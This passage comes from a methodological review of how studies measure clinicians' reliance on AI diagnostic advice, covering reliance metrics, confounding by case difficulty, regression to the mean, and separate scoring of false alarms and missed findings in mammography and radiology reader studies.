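The hoarseness card did include a possible clue, the share of the model's passes over the recordings that favoured its category. But readers' improvement with the card did not vary with that share. Hou and colleagues point out that the share measures how stable the model's answer was, not the probability that the answer was right.

Adoption alone is also a poor measure of skill, because a reader who avoids bad advice by ignoring all advice gains nothing from the good advice. Adoption ranged from 67.4% of disagreements among the six postgraduate trainees to 9.2% among the six chief physicians, but accuracy with the card rose by 13.3 points for the trainees and 3.3 points for the chief physicians. With so few people at each level, the study did not clearly establish that seniority affected either adoption or the gain in accuracy.

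### Three meanings of over-reliance

Recording an answer before and after advice is a method from psychology. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, trace it to research on "judge-advisor systems", in which a "judge" makes a decision after hearing from an "advisor". Researchers in that field mostly studied how much advice people accept, whatever its quality. Later work on automation distinguished misuse of a machine from disuse, and more recent studies of AI advice assess case by case whether a person was right to follow it.

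The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, but "accepting" can mean at least three things. The table below shows each of them for the readings in the hoarseness study where the AI was wrong. The first row is calculated from the reported agreement rates.

| Meaning of accepting wrong advice | Readings | Rate |
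|---|---|---|
| The final answer matches the AI's | 129 of 264 | 48.9% |
| The reader disagreed at first, then adopted the AI's answer | 57 of 189 | 30.2% |
| The reader was right at first, then adopted the AI's answer | 24 of 102 | 23.5% |

The first figure is twice the third, mainly because it includes 72 readings in which the reader had already chosen the AI's wrong category before seeing the AI's output. The second figure includes the 33 readings in which the reader changed one wrong answer to another. Those changes don't affect accuracy, but a change from a mistaken benign diagnosis to a mistaken cancer diagnosis, or the reverse, could alter how soon someone examines the patient's larynx.

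Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Under what influence* that agreement and the number of switches are insufficient measures. They applied a larger set of measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians agreed with the AI in up to 81% of decisions, yet the team's index of AI influence never exceeded 0.27.

When answers are numbers, such as a probability of cancer, investigators can measure how far a reader moved towards the advice. One formula in the paper divides the change in the reader's answer by the distance between the first answer and the advice. A reader who goes from 40% to 50% after seeing an AI figure of 80% has moved a quarter of the way. The result doesn't depend on whether the advice was good, so investigators still have to calculate it separately for good and bad advice.

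### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues propose a pair of measures that count only cases in which following the AI or not makes the difference between a right and a wrong answer:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of readings that became right, among those in which the reader was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of readings that stayed right, among those in which the reader was right at first and the AI was wrong.

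RAIR is the beneficial switch rate on AI-right cases, and RSR is 100% minus the harmful switch rate on AI-wrong cases. In the hoarseness study, RAIR is 94/240 (39.2%) and RSR is 74/102 (72.5%). A perfect reader would score 100% on both.

Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the reader's first answer matches the AI's. If the reader then keeps the answer, nobody can tell whether the reader relied on the AI or on their own judgment. If the reader changes it, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that the change counts as reliance. The exclusion makes sense for the two-answer questions they had in mind. With seven categories, their pair of measures also leaves out the 87 readings in which the reader and the AI gave different wrong answers. It uses 342 of the 800 readings and gives no information about background revision.

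The investigators tested the measures on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it. The investigators chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

| | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
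| Verdict with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Highlighting raised RAIR by about 9 points (P = 0.05) without a clear change in RSR. Accuracy with AI hardly differed between the groups, and RAIR and RSR together show where that small difference came from.

RAIR and RSR should be reported together because a change in the display can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-only explanations but lowered RSR compared with no explanation, so an investigator who reported only RAIR would have recommended the examples.

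Combining changes for better and for worse into one score hides trade-offs between them. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Such a score goes up if people just follow an AI more often and the AI is right more often than wrong.

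Schemmer and colleagues also set a threshold, calling reliance appropriate only if the person with AI is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. The clinicians in the hoarseness study fail this test, with 56.8% accuracy against the AI's 67.0% over the same readings. So do the PulmoFoundation pathologists, who reached 91.7% with an AI that was right in 97.7% of readings. The test is a demanding standard for whether people and AI complement each other, but clinicians can fail it even when the AI greatly benefits patients, so it is a poor way to judge whether the AI is worth having.

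### Odds of following and resisting

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, use "technological dominance" to mean the influence an AI system can have on human judgement. They divide it into a harmful part, automation bias, and a helpful part, which they call algorithm appreciation. In the eight-cell table, evidence of automation bias comes from readings where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Evidence of algorithm appreciation comes from readings where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right.

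The later paper by Campagner and colleagues includes formulas that use odds to compare such patterns. One formula divides the odds of wrongly keeping one's own answer by the odds of rightly adopting the AI's. In the hoarseness study, readers did the first in 146 of the 800 readings and the second in 94, so the result is (146/654) ÷ (94/706), or about 1.7. A value above 1 means that readers missed good advice more often than they took it.

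The result here also depends on the choice of total. If an investigator used only the 240 readings in which either outcome was possible, the same counts would give 2.4. RAIR (39.2%) contains the same information and is easier to interpret.

### Separating too much trust from misplaced trust

All the measures so far score a decision by its outcome. Suppose that on a certain kind of case, an AI is right 95% of the time and a reader 60%. A reader who switches to the AI's answer on such a case has made a sensible choice, even if the AI turns out to be wrong. The eight-cell table still records a harmful switch. This correctly counts the harm, since the patient still gets the wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the reader trusted the AI too much.

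Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, try to separate these questions. They define reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They compare people's performance with the best an ideal decision-maker could do, first at the same reliance level and then at any level. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

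The published counts from the hoarseness study allow a rough version of this calculation, which treats all the readers as one.

| Way of deciding | Right answers in 800 readings |
|---|---|
| Keep every first answer | 398 |
| Readers' actual decisions | 454 |
| Follow the AI every time | 536 |
| Follow the AI in 151 disagreements, all chosen perfectly | 549 |
| Always pick whichever of the two answers is right | 638 |

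Readers switched to the AI's answer in 151 of 429 disagreements, a reliance level of 35.2%. If they had made all 151 switches where the AI was right and they were wrong, they would have finished with 296 + 102 + 151 = 549 right answers. The reliance loss is the 89 answers between 549 and the perfect score of 638. The discrimination loss is the 95 answers between 549 and the readers' actual score of 454, including a net 14 right answers they lost by moving to a category that neither they nor the AI had first chosen. Guo, Wu and colleagues would divide both losses by 102, the difference between the perfect score and the score from the better blanket rule, always following the AI.

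By this measure, the clinicians followed the AI too rarely, even though wrong output led them to change 28 right answers to wrong ones. Switching more often would have raised their average accuracy, but probably also the number of harmful switches.

No clinician could reach the perfect score, because it assumes knowing which answer is right in every case. Guo, Wu and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper limit. They also calculate a lower figure by grouping similar cases and finding the best rule for each group, which requires data on individual cases. With a more realistic target, the total shortfall would be smaller and might divide differently among its components.

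Investigators may recommend different remedies depending on whether people follow AI too often or follow it on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, online participants answered law school admission questions with AI help. Explanations improved their answers when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and Bansal's team suspected over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling those participants to trust the AI less would have done little good, but showing them which kinds of question it tended to get wrong might have helped.

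The framework can't replace measuring the loss in accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong, because both of its components mix readings where the AI was right with readings where it was wrong. After a clinic changed its display, both components could shrink even though its clinicians abandoned more correct answers after seeing wrong AI output.

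## Telling the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case

Some cases, such as a tumour hidden in dense breast tissue or a hoarse voice that would fit three different diseases, are hard for both the AI and the clinician. Readers would therefore be less accurate on cases the AI gets wrong than on cases it gets right, even if they never saw its output. An investigator who compares only aided readings will count this difference in difficulty as harm from the AI. This is confounding, because difficulty affects both whether the AI is wrong and whether the reader is.

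The cases an AI gets wrong are often also hard for clinicians. In the PulmoFoundation trial by Guo and colleagues, most of the cases the AI got wrong were among those the pathologists found hardest. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an AI model whose treatment advice was good overall but worse on complex cases. Physicians deciding such cases alone chose an optimal treatment only 47.1% of the time, and they picked an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same patient.

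Confounding can also hide harm. Suppose an AI fails mainly on images with an unusual label or marker that people ignore. Without AI, readers are right on 90% of the AI-wrong cases and 80% of the AI-right cases. With AI, they are right on 85% of both. Aided accuracy is the same in the two groups, even though wrong output lowered readers' accuracy on the AI-wrong cases by 5 points.

### Three quantities in the hoarseness study

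Hou and colleagues had clinicians' answers both with and without the AI, so their data show how much of the difference in accuracy between cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong existed before clinicians saw the AI's card.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 55.2% | 70.0% | +14.7 points |
| AI wrong | 38.6% | 29.9% | −8.7 points |
| Gap | 17 points | 40 points | 23 points |

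The 40-point gap shows how much less reliable the clinicians' final answers were when the AI was wrong. A department head who wants to know how often an aided diagnosis will be right when the AI has failed needs the 29.9% figure, whatever the reason for it. The gap doesn't measure the harm from wrong advice, because the clinicians working alone were already 17 points less accurate on the AI-wrong cases, a difference that reflects how much harder those cases were for people. Of these figures, only the 8.7-point loss estimates how much seeing a wrong card reduced accuracy.

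The remaining 14.7 points of the gap are the gain on AI-right cases. In general:

**aided gap = unaided gap + G + L**

A card that helped clinicians more when it was right would widen the aided gap without harming anyone. A large aided gap can therefore come from hard cases, useful advice or harmful advice, and the aided readings alone don't show which.

### Eardrums and an invented AI

Investigators who write the AI's errors themselves can create the same confounding by accident. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 primary care physicians and medical students in Sweden. Participants classified each eardrum as normal, acutely infected, or having fluid behind it without acute infection. Immediately afterwards, they saw the same photographs in a new order,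 each with a probability for every diagnosis that appeared to come from an AI. One investigator had made up the probabilities, which favoured the correct diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

With the invented AI, participants were right on 83% of the 18 photographs and 25% of the three, a gap of 58 points. Without it, they had been right on 67% and 41%. So 26 of the 58 points were there from the start, and the loss was 16 points. (The paper's table of individual decisions implies 78% instead of 83% for the aided answers on the 18 photographs. The figures for the other three agree.)

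Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that the three photographs seemed harder, and suggest that this made the wrong advice harder to spot and so exaggerated automation bias. That is plausible. When working without AI, participants had also been less confident about these three, at 3.2 on a six-point scale compared with 4.0 for the rest. Subtracting unaided accuracy removes the 26 points, but it doesn't show how much accuracy participants would have lost if the wrong advice had been on easier photographs. With only three photographs, one unusual eardrum could also change the result considerably.

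### Comparing changes instead of levels

Comparing aided and unaided readings of the same cases is the basic way to separate the effect of wrong advice from case difficulty, because each case is equally hard in both conditions. The comparison assumes that only the AI output changed between readings. In the hoarseness and eardrum studies, clinicians always gave the aided answer second, so the measured loss of accuracy also includes any effect of looking at the case again.

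Difference in differences removes some of that effect. Investigators subtract the change in accuracy on AI-wrong cases from the change on AI-right cases, which gives 23 points in the hoarseness study. If a second look without the card would have raised accuracy by 3 points on every kind of case, the true gain on AI-right cases would be 11.7 points instead of 14.7, and the true loss on AI-wrong cases would be 11.7 instead of 8.7, but the difference would still be 23.

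This works only if a second look has the same effect on AI-right and AI-wrong cases, an assumption called parallel trends. The assumption may fail when the AI-wrong cases are harder, since people may correct a slip on an easy case but stay puzzled by a hard one. The result also equals G + L, so it measures how much the output's effect depends on whether the output is right, rather than the harm from wrong output alone. An AI that added 23 points when right and did no harm when wrong would produce the same figure.

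### Matching cases on difficulty

If a study has no unaided readings, investigators can use difficulty scores from elsewhere, such as the share of other clinicians who got each case right without AI. They pair each case where the AI was wrong with a similarly difficult case where it was right, then compare aided accuracy within the pairs. If the matching works, the unaided gap is close to zero, and the aided gap is again G + L.

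But two cases with the same difficulty score can be hard for different reasons. Half of all readers may miss one cancer because it is faint and another because it looks like a harmless cyst, and an AI mark would help much more with the faint one. There may also be too few hard AI-right cases to match with the hard AI-wrong ones. Dropping the unmatched AI-wrong cases limits the result to AI errors on easier cases.

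The difficulty scores have to come from people who haven't seen the AI output. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians rated the cases the AI got wrong as more difficult when they saw its predictions than when they worked alone. Matching cases on the aided ratings would count part of the AI's effect as case difficulty.

### Regression with reader and case effects

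A regression model can use all the readings at once and allow for some readers being better and some cases being harder. A typical model for a reader study is:

**log-odds of a right answer = reader skill + case easiness + A × aided + B × (aided and AI wrong)**

The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and "aided" is 1 for a reading with AI and 0 for one without. A is the effect of correct AI output, and A + B is the effect of wrong output. Hou and colleagues fitted models of this kind and found that the card multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.28 in cases where the AI was right and by 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.86) in cases where it was wrong.

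The case term removes confounding only if the data include unaided readings. If every reading of a case is done with the same AI output, the model cannot separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case. Software will still produce an estimate, but usually by making the doubtful assumption that the AI's errors are unrelated to difficulty.

Even with unaided readings, the model assumes a reader's skill and a case's easiness add up. A reader who is generally weak but excellent at one disease doesn't fit that assumption. Investigators can add a term for each combination of reader and case, but this changes what the odds ratio means, as explained below.

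### Assigning right and wrong advice at random

When correct and wrong advice are assigned at random, difficult cases are no more likely than easy ones to get wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents read 15 invented breast imaging reports. Each report had two versions, one with a fitting estimate of cancer risk and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw one version of each report, chosen at random.

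The residents recommended the right management in 84.0% of readings with fitting estimates and 67.3% with misleading ones. Case difficulty can't explain the 17-point gap, because both conditions used the same 15 cases. The gap was 32 points among the ten early-stage residents (77.3% against 45.3%) and about 1 point among the ten advanced residents.

Studies can also assign each reader to one kind of advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Each physician was randomised to either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate errors. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so comparing everyone in the two groups understates the effect on those who read the suggestions. The breast imaging study avoided differences in skill between groups by giving every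 resident some correct and some wrong suggestions.

Neither experiment included readings without advice, so neither can show how much of its effect is gain from correct advice and how much is loss from wrong advice. Adding a third version of each case, with no AI output, would separate the two. The sepsis experiment used a simpler form of this, withholding the advice on one randomly chosen case per participant, which yielded 225 unaided decisions.

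The result applies to the cases the investigators chose, but a real AI's errors are concentrated in particular kinds of case. To account for this, investigators can assign wrong advice separately within easy, medium and hard cases, measure the loss of accuracy in each group, and weight the three losses by how often the real AI fails in each.

### Floors, ceilings and odds ratios

A reader who is right 10% of the time can't lose more than 10 percentage points, and one who is right 95% of the time can't gain more than 5. These limits are called floor and ceiling effects. A small loss on very hard cases therefore doesn't show that readers resisted the wrong output, since they may have had little accuracy to lose. Wrong output can push accuracy below the level of guessing, to as low as zero. In the eardrum study, medical students working alone were right on 35% of the photographs the AI got wrong,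 about the same as guessing among three answers. With the AI, they were right on 17%.

Odds ratios allow for the limits of 0% and 100% by treating a change near either one as larger than the same change in the middle. Halving the odds of a correct answer lowers a reader's accuracy from 60% to 43%, a loss of 17 points, but from 95% to 90% or from 10% to 5%, a loss of about 5 points. Percentage points and odds ratios can therefore rank the same losses differently. The table shows accuracy on the three photographs that the AI got wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the figures Hedman and colleagues report.

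| Clinical experience | Without AI | With wrong output | Loss in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 | 0.38 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.47 |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 | 0.51 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 | 0.44 |

The most experienced physicians lost the most points, but the students had the largest loss as measured by odds ratio, where theirs was the lowest. Neither ranking is reliable, because there were only three photographs and 34 physicians in the most experienced group.

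The paper concludes that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced physicians, which is hard to reconcile with a 20-point fall. The conclusion rests on an automation bias score of 0.9, where values above 1 are meant to indicate that the AI misled people. On the AI-wrong photographs, the score is roughly right answers lost divided by right answers kept, so 0.9 means that these physicians lost nearly half of their right answers.

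Odds ratios also depend on which terms the statistical model includes. For the overall rise from 49.8% to 56.8% in the hoarseness study, the same answers give an odds ratio of 1.33 when it is calculated directly from the percentages, 1.49 in the main model with reader and case effects, and 1.92 after Hou and colleagues added a term for each combination of reader and patient. An odds ratio from a model with these terms compares the odds for one reader and one patient, and is usually further from 1 than the ratio for the whole group.

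The number of wrong diagnoses is what matters to patients, so percentage points are the better main measure of lost accuracy. If investigators also report each group's accuracy with and without AI, anyone can calculate the simple odds ratio. A claim that one group of readers loses more accuracy than another is most convincing when it holds on both scales.

### Regression to the mean

Investigators often want to know whether AI helps more on hard cases or does more harm to strong readers. If they sort cases or readers by their unaided results and then compare aided with unaided accuracy in each group, they can find an effect that does not exist.

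Suppose 80 cancers are all equally hard, and each of three readers has a 50% chance of finding any one of them. The readers ignore the AI, so it has no effect. In the unaided session, chance alone will typically leave 10 cancers that nobody finds, 30 that one reader finds, 30 that two find and 10 that all three find. The investigators call a cancer difficult if at most one reader found it.

| Group, sorted by the same unaided readings | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI | Apparent effect |
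|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 40 | 30 of 120 (25%) | 60 of 120 (50%) | +25 points |
| Easy | 40 | 90 of 120 (75%) | 60 of 120 (50%) | −25 points |

Regression to the mean makes the AI seem to help greatly on difficult cancers and do great harm on easy ones. The "difficult" cancers were those on which the readers had been unlucky the first time, and their luck was average the next time. In a real study, cancers do differ in difficulty, so regression to the mean would explain only part of such a change.

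If three other clinicians sort the cancers instead, chance again gives 40 difficult and 40 easy ones. The study's readers didn't do the sorting, so their good and bad luck is spread evenly over both groups. The readers find 50% of the cancers in each group both with and without AI, and the false effect disappears. If no other clinicians are available, investigators can sort the cases by the unaided answers of half the readers, measure the effect in the other half, then swap the halves and average the results.

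Sorting readers by skill causes the same problem, which can be avoided by measuring skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another. Yu and colleagues tried both approaches with 140 radiologists. When they used the same X-rays for both measurements, each extra point of unaided error seemed to add 0.36 points to the benefit from AI, and the relation was highly significant. When they used separate X-rays, it was no longer statistically significant. Splitting the cases makes the skill score less precise, which weakens any real relation, but Yu and colleagues corrected for that.

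Regression to the mean becomes a problem if investigators choose where to inject errors by looking at the study readers' unaided answers. If they pick cases that these readers got right, some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, and accuracy would fall on a second reading even with no advice. Sorting cases by whether the AI was right doesn't cause this problem, because the AI's errors don't depend on the readers' luck in the unaided session.

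### Which readers did the mammography software hinder?

*How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalyses the British trial of mammography software, which had 50 readers and 180 cases. The reanalysis illustrates most of these difficulties. The trial had found no significant average effect, but Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that benefit and harm had cancelled out, and looked at the 60 cancers in more detail.

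They defined a cancer's difficulty, d, as the share of the 50 readers who missed it without the software. The average difficulty was 0.24. Eighteen cancers had a difficulty of 0, meaning every reader found them unaided, so the software could not improve their detection. They defined a reader's discriminating ability, s, as unaided sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for a reader who recalls women with and without cancer equally often, and 1 for a reader who makes no mistakes. The readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

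The team then fitted two logistic regressions, one to the unaided and one to the aided readings. Each predicts the log-odds that a reader of ability s recalls a cancer of difficulty d:

**log-odds of recall = constant + terms in d + terms in s + terms in d × s**

The models could include squares and cubes of case difficulty (d) and reader ability (s), after a transformation that stretches values near 0 and 1. A stepwise procedure added a term only if it improved the fit by more than a set penalty for complexity. Both final models included products of d and s, so the effect of difficulty varied with the reader's ability. The estimated impact of the software is the aided probability minus the unaided probability for each combination of d and s. As a check, the team directly modelled how often the software helped or hindered a decision, and found the same pattern.

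At best, the software raised the estimated chance of recall from 66% to 75%, for a reader of below-average ability and a fairly easy cancer. At worst, it lowered the chance from 74% to 51%, for the ablest reader and a cancer that half the readers had missed. Povyakalo and colleagues then used a plot of these estimates to divide the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, and went back to the actual decisions:

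- For the 44 less discriminating readers, sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 points with the software (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8).
- For the 6 most discriminating readers, sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

The software also did much worse on the harder cancers, correctly marking only 4 of 15, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones (another table in the paper gives the total correctly marked as 45 instead of 41). Wrong or missing marks could therefore explain the fall, and the same group's earlier experiment, in which the software made more errors, supports that explanation. But when the team analyzed correctly and incorrectly marked cancers separately, it found no significant effect in either group. The analysis links the harm more clearly to difficulty than to software errors.

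The 14.5-point fall is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests. It amounts to about 13 fewer recalls in 89 readings by six people. Povyakalo and colleagues call the method exploratory because they chose the dividing lines after seeing where the harm was.

They doubt that regression to the mean influenced the results, because the readers' ability was not significantly correlated with their unaided sensitivity (P = 0.08). This is weak evidence, because the same unaided readings were used both to identify the six best readers and as their baseline. The six found 40% of the harder cancers without the software and about 26% with it, while the other readers found 29% without it. If the six were no better than the others on these cancers and had just been lucky, their sensitivity would have dropped to about 29% on a second reading even without the software. That assumption is extreme,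 since the best readers overall are probably somewhat better at hard cancers too, but it shows that luck could account for much of the fall. Sorting the cancers by difficulty has the opposite effect, because it makes the harder ones look easier the second time, but this effect is small with 50 readers per cancer.

The study provides good evidence that an average effect of zero can hide opposite effects, but weaker evidence that computer aids hinder the best readers in particular. To test that claim, investigators could measure readers' ability on separate cases, estimate case difficulty from other readers' results, and set the cutoffs in advance. Yu and colleagues came closest to this design by using separate sets of X-rays, and they did not find that weaker radiologists consistently benefited more than stronger ones.

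## Measuring false alarms and missed findings separately

A single loss figure for all AI-wrong cases mixes false alarms with missed findings, and the result depends on how many AI errors of each kind the case set contains. Investigators can calculate two losses instead:

- The specificity loss is specificity without AI minus specificity with it, on disease-free cases that the AI flags.
- The sensitivity loss is sensitivity without AI minus sensitivity with it, on diseased cases that the AI leaves unflagged.

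In screening, AI false positives far outnumber false negatives because so few people have the disease. An AI system that assessed screening mammograms on its own had a sensitivity of 74.4% and a specificity of 86.3% when only its "elevated risk" category counted as a warning (Imaging Technology News, 2025). Among 1,000 women, 5 of whom have cancer, a system with those rates would miss about 1.3 cancers and flag about 136 healthy women. Counting "intermediate risk" as a warning too raised sensitivity to 94.0% and the share of women flagged from 14.0% to 41.8%. Among the same 1,000 women, the system would then miss about 0.3 cancers and flag about 413 healthy women.

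The two errors also have different consequences. A false alarm usually means worry and more tests for a healthy woman, while a missed cancer can delay treatment. Weighting the errors differently requires a separate figure for each.

### Opposite changes in the same study

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme on the 60 mammograms that Hall described. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with marks from a commercial system on every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The AI had flagged 26 of the 40 women with cancer and 14 of the 20 healthy women.

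| AI error | Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative | 14 | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% | 32 points |
| False positive | 14 | Specificity | 21% | 39% | −18 points |

These figures are medians across the ten readers. If we treat them as averages, accuracy on all 28 AI-wrong cases fell from 46% to 39%, a loss of only 7 points. With about a hundred false positives for every false negative, as in the screening example above, the same two results would average to an improvement of about 17 points, so the AI's mistakes would seem to help readers.

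Eye tracking showed that readers fixated slightly less often on the mammograms with missed cancers with AI than without it (0.44 versus 0.47 times a second), which is consistent with a less thorough search.

According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers focus on reducing false negatives, since readers may dismiss false positives. Hall similarly concludes that false-positive marks pose comparatively little risk to radiologists' judgement. The rise in specificity only weakly supports this conclusion. With AI, the median reader still recalled about 61% of the healthy women the AI had flagged, and the improvement may not have come from readers judging the marks well.

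### Did the readers simply recall fewer women?

Readers recalled fewer women in both groups when they read with AI. Their recall rate fell from 71% to 39% for women whose cancers the AI missed, and from 79% to 61% for the healthy women it flagged. If they had only followed the AI's marks, they would have recalled more of the healthy women. They may instead have required stronger evidence to recall anyone in the second round. All ten read without AI first, so a general drift towards recalling fewer women would look like an effect of the AI.

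Results on the cases the AI got right can help separate these explanations. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* gives accuracy on each kind of case for three radiologists who looked for lung lesions on X-rays with and without simulated AI boxes. The table, calculated from those figures, shows how often each radiologist reported a lesion without and with the boxes.

| X-rays | Number | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
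|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, box on it | 96 | 70% → 83% | 82% → 99% | 64% → 85% |
| Lesion, no box | 12 | 58% → 67% | 67% → 17% | 42% → 58% |
| No lesion, false box | 12 | 0% → 8% | 42% → 83% | 0% → 17% |
| No lesion, no box | 48 | 6% → 27% | 35% → 2% | 4% → 13% |

Radiologist 2 followed the boxes, reporting more lesions where there was a box and fewer where there wasn't. Radiologists 1 and 3 reported more lesions in every group, including healthy X-rays with no box, so they seem to have lowered their threshold for reporting one. On the 24 AI-wrong X-rays in the table, each had the same overall accuracy with and without boxes, so a single loss figure would be zero for both of them, even though their false alarms went up and their misses went down. Some of these changes amount to only one or two X-rays. All three radiologists also read with boxes first, so the lower threshold may have been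 an effect of the session.

If the screening readers had become less willing to recall women in general, they should also have recalled fewer of the 26 cancers the AI flagged and fewer of the six healthy women it didn't flag. If they recalled as many of the 26 as before, or more, the missing marks would better explain the 32-point fall. The study's abstract doesn't give accuracy for either group, and six healthy women are too few for a firm answer.

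A third possible explanation is that low AI scores reassured readers. AuntMinnie reproduces one healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI had placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. If readers could see the scores, they may have taken 35 out of 100 to mean "probably harmless", even though the output counted as a false positive. Investigators could check this by comparing recall rates for high-scoring and low-scoring marks.

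### When misses and false alarms both rise

In another experiment, six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The investigators invented the AI output, which was wrong for 12 patients. It called four patients with cancer normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. The investigators told the radiologists in some sessions that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would not. In the last session, a box also outlined the suspicious area whenever the AI called an X-ray abnormal. The results below are for five radiologists, because the sixth suspected that the experiment was about the readers' own behaviour.

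| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | False alarms when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

A general change in caution can't explain these results. With AI, the radiologists asked for fewer scans of patients with cancer whom it had labelled normal, and more scans of healthy patients whom it had labelled abnormal. They were also more accurate when its output was correct.

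When the AI result stayed on file without boxes, wrong output lowered sensitivity by 30 points and specificity by 35. The specificity loss was much larger relative to the radiologists' unaided accuracy. Working alone, they had caught the four cancers 97% of the time and cleared the eight healthy patients only 49% of the time, so wrong output removed a net 31% of their correct answers on the cancers and 71% on the healthy patients. Both estimates are rough, because the sensitivity loss comes from 20 readings per session and the 95% confidence interval for the unaided false-alarm rate runs from 19% to 82%.

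Boxes seem to have reduced misses from 33.0% to 20.7%, even though X-rays the AI called normal looked the same in both sessions. The investigators suggest that boxes on the abnormal X-rays left radiologists more attention for the others. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may also have helped.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* used real AI false positives. Its nine readers examined 20 scans, ten of which had a false AI finding. Overall specificity was 0.79 both with and without AI. With AI, it fell from 0.81 to 0.66 among the three inexperienced readers and rose in both more experienced groups, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

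Specificity also did not capture part of the effect on patient care. Readers rated each artery segment from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm), and only a 3 or 4 counted as a false alarm. But a reader who moves from "certainly not" to "likely not" may still order another scan. For the ten false AI findings, the inexperienced readers recommended follow-up in 10 of 30 readings without AI and 22 of 30 with it. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Investigators should therefore count unnecessary follow-up as well as wrong diagnoses.

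The investigators did not deliberately include scans on which the AI had missed an aneurysm, so the study can't show how much sensitivity readers lose when the AI misses one. Many readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software for high sensitivity, and they worried little about what it might miss. Such readers may be especially vulnerable to an AI false negative.

### Scoring by lesion

A reader can recall a woman who has cancer but mark the wrong area as suspicious. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, reanalysed data from the British trial of mammography software. They compared the suspicious areas that the trial's 50 readers had marked on paper diagrams with the true locations of 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall.

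| Decision | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled, cancer identified | 1,242 | 1,254 |
| Recalled for something else | 196 | 196 |
| Not recalled | 704 | 692 |

When readers recalled a patient with cancer, about one recall in seven was for something other than the cancer. Such a recall might still lead to a diagnosis, but the follow-up tests would start in the wrong place. Readers made 196 of these recalls with the software and 196 without it, but only 78 combinations of reader and cancer appeared in both groups. Without the software, readers' sensitivity was 67% if any recall counted, but 58% if they had to identify the cancer.

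The 45 cancers appeared as 82 separate features on the mammograms, and the software had correctly marked 48 of them. The next table shows, in percentage points, how readers' assessments changed when they used the software.

| Area on the mammogram | Marked by readers | Judged suspicious by readers |
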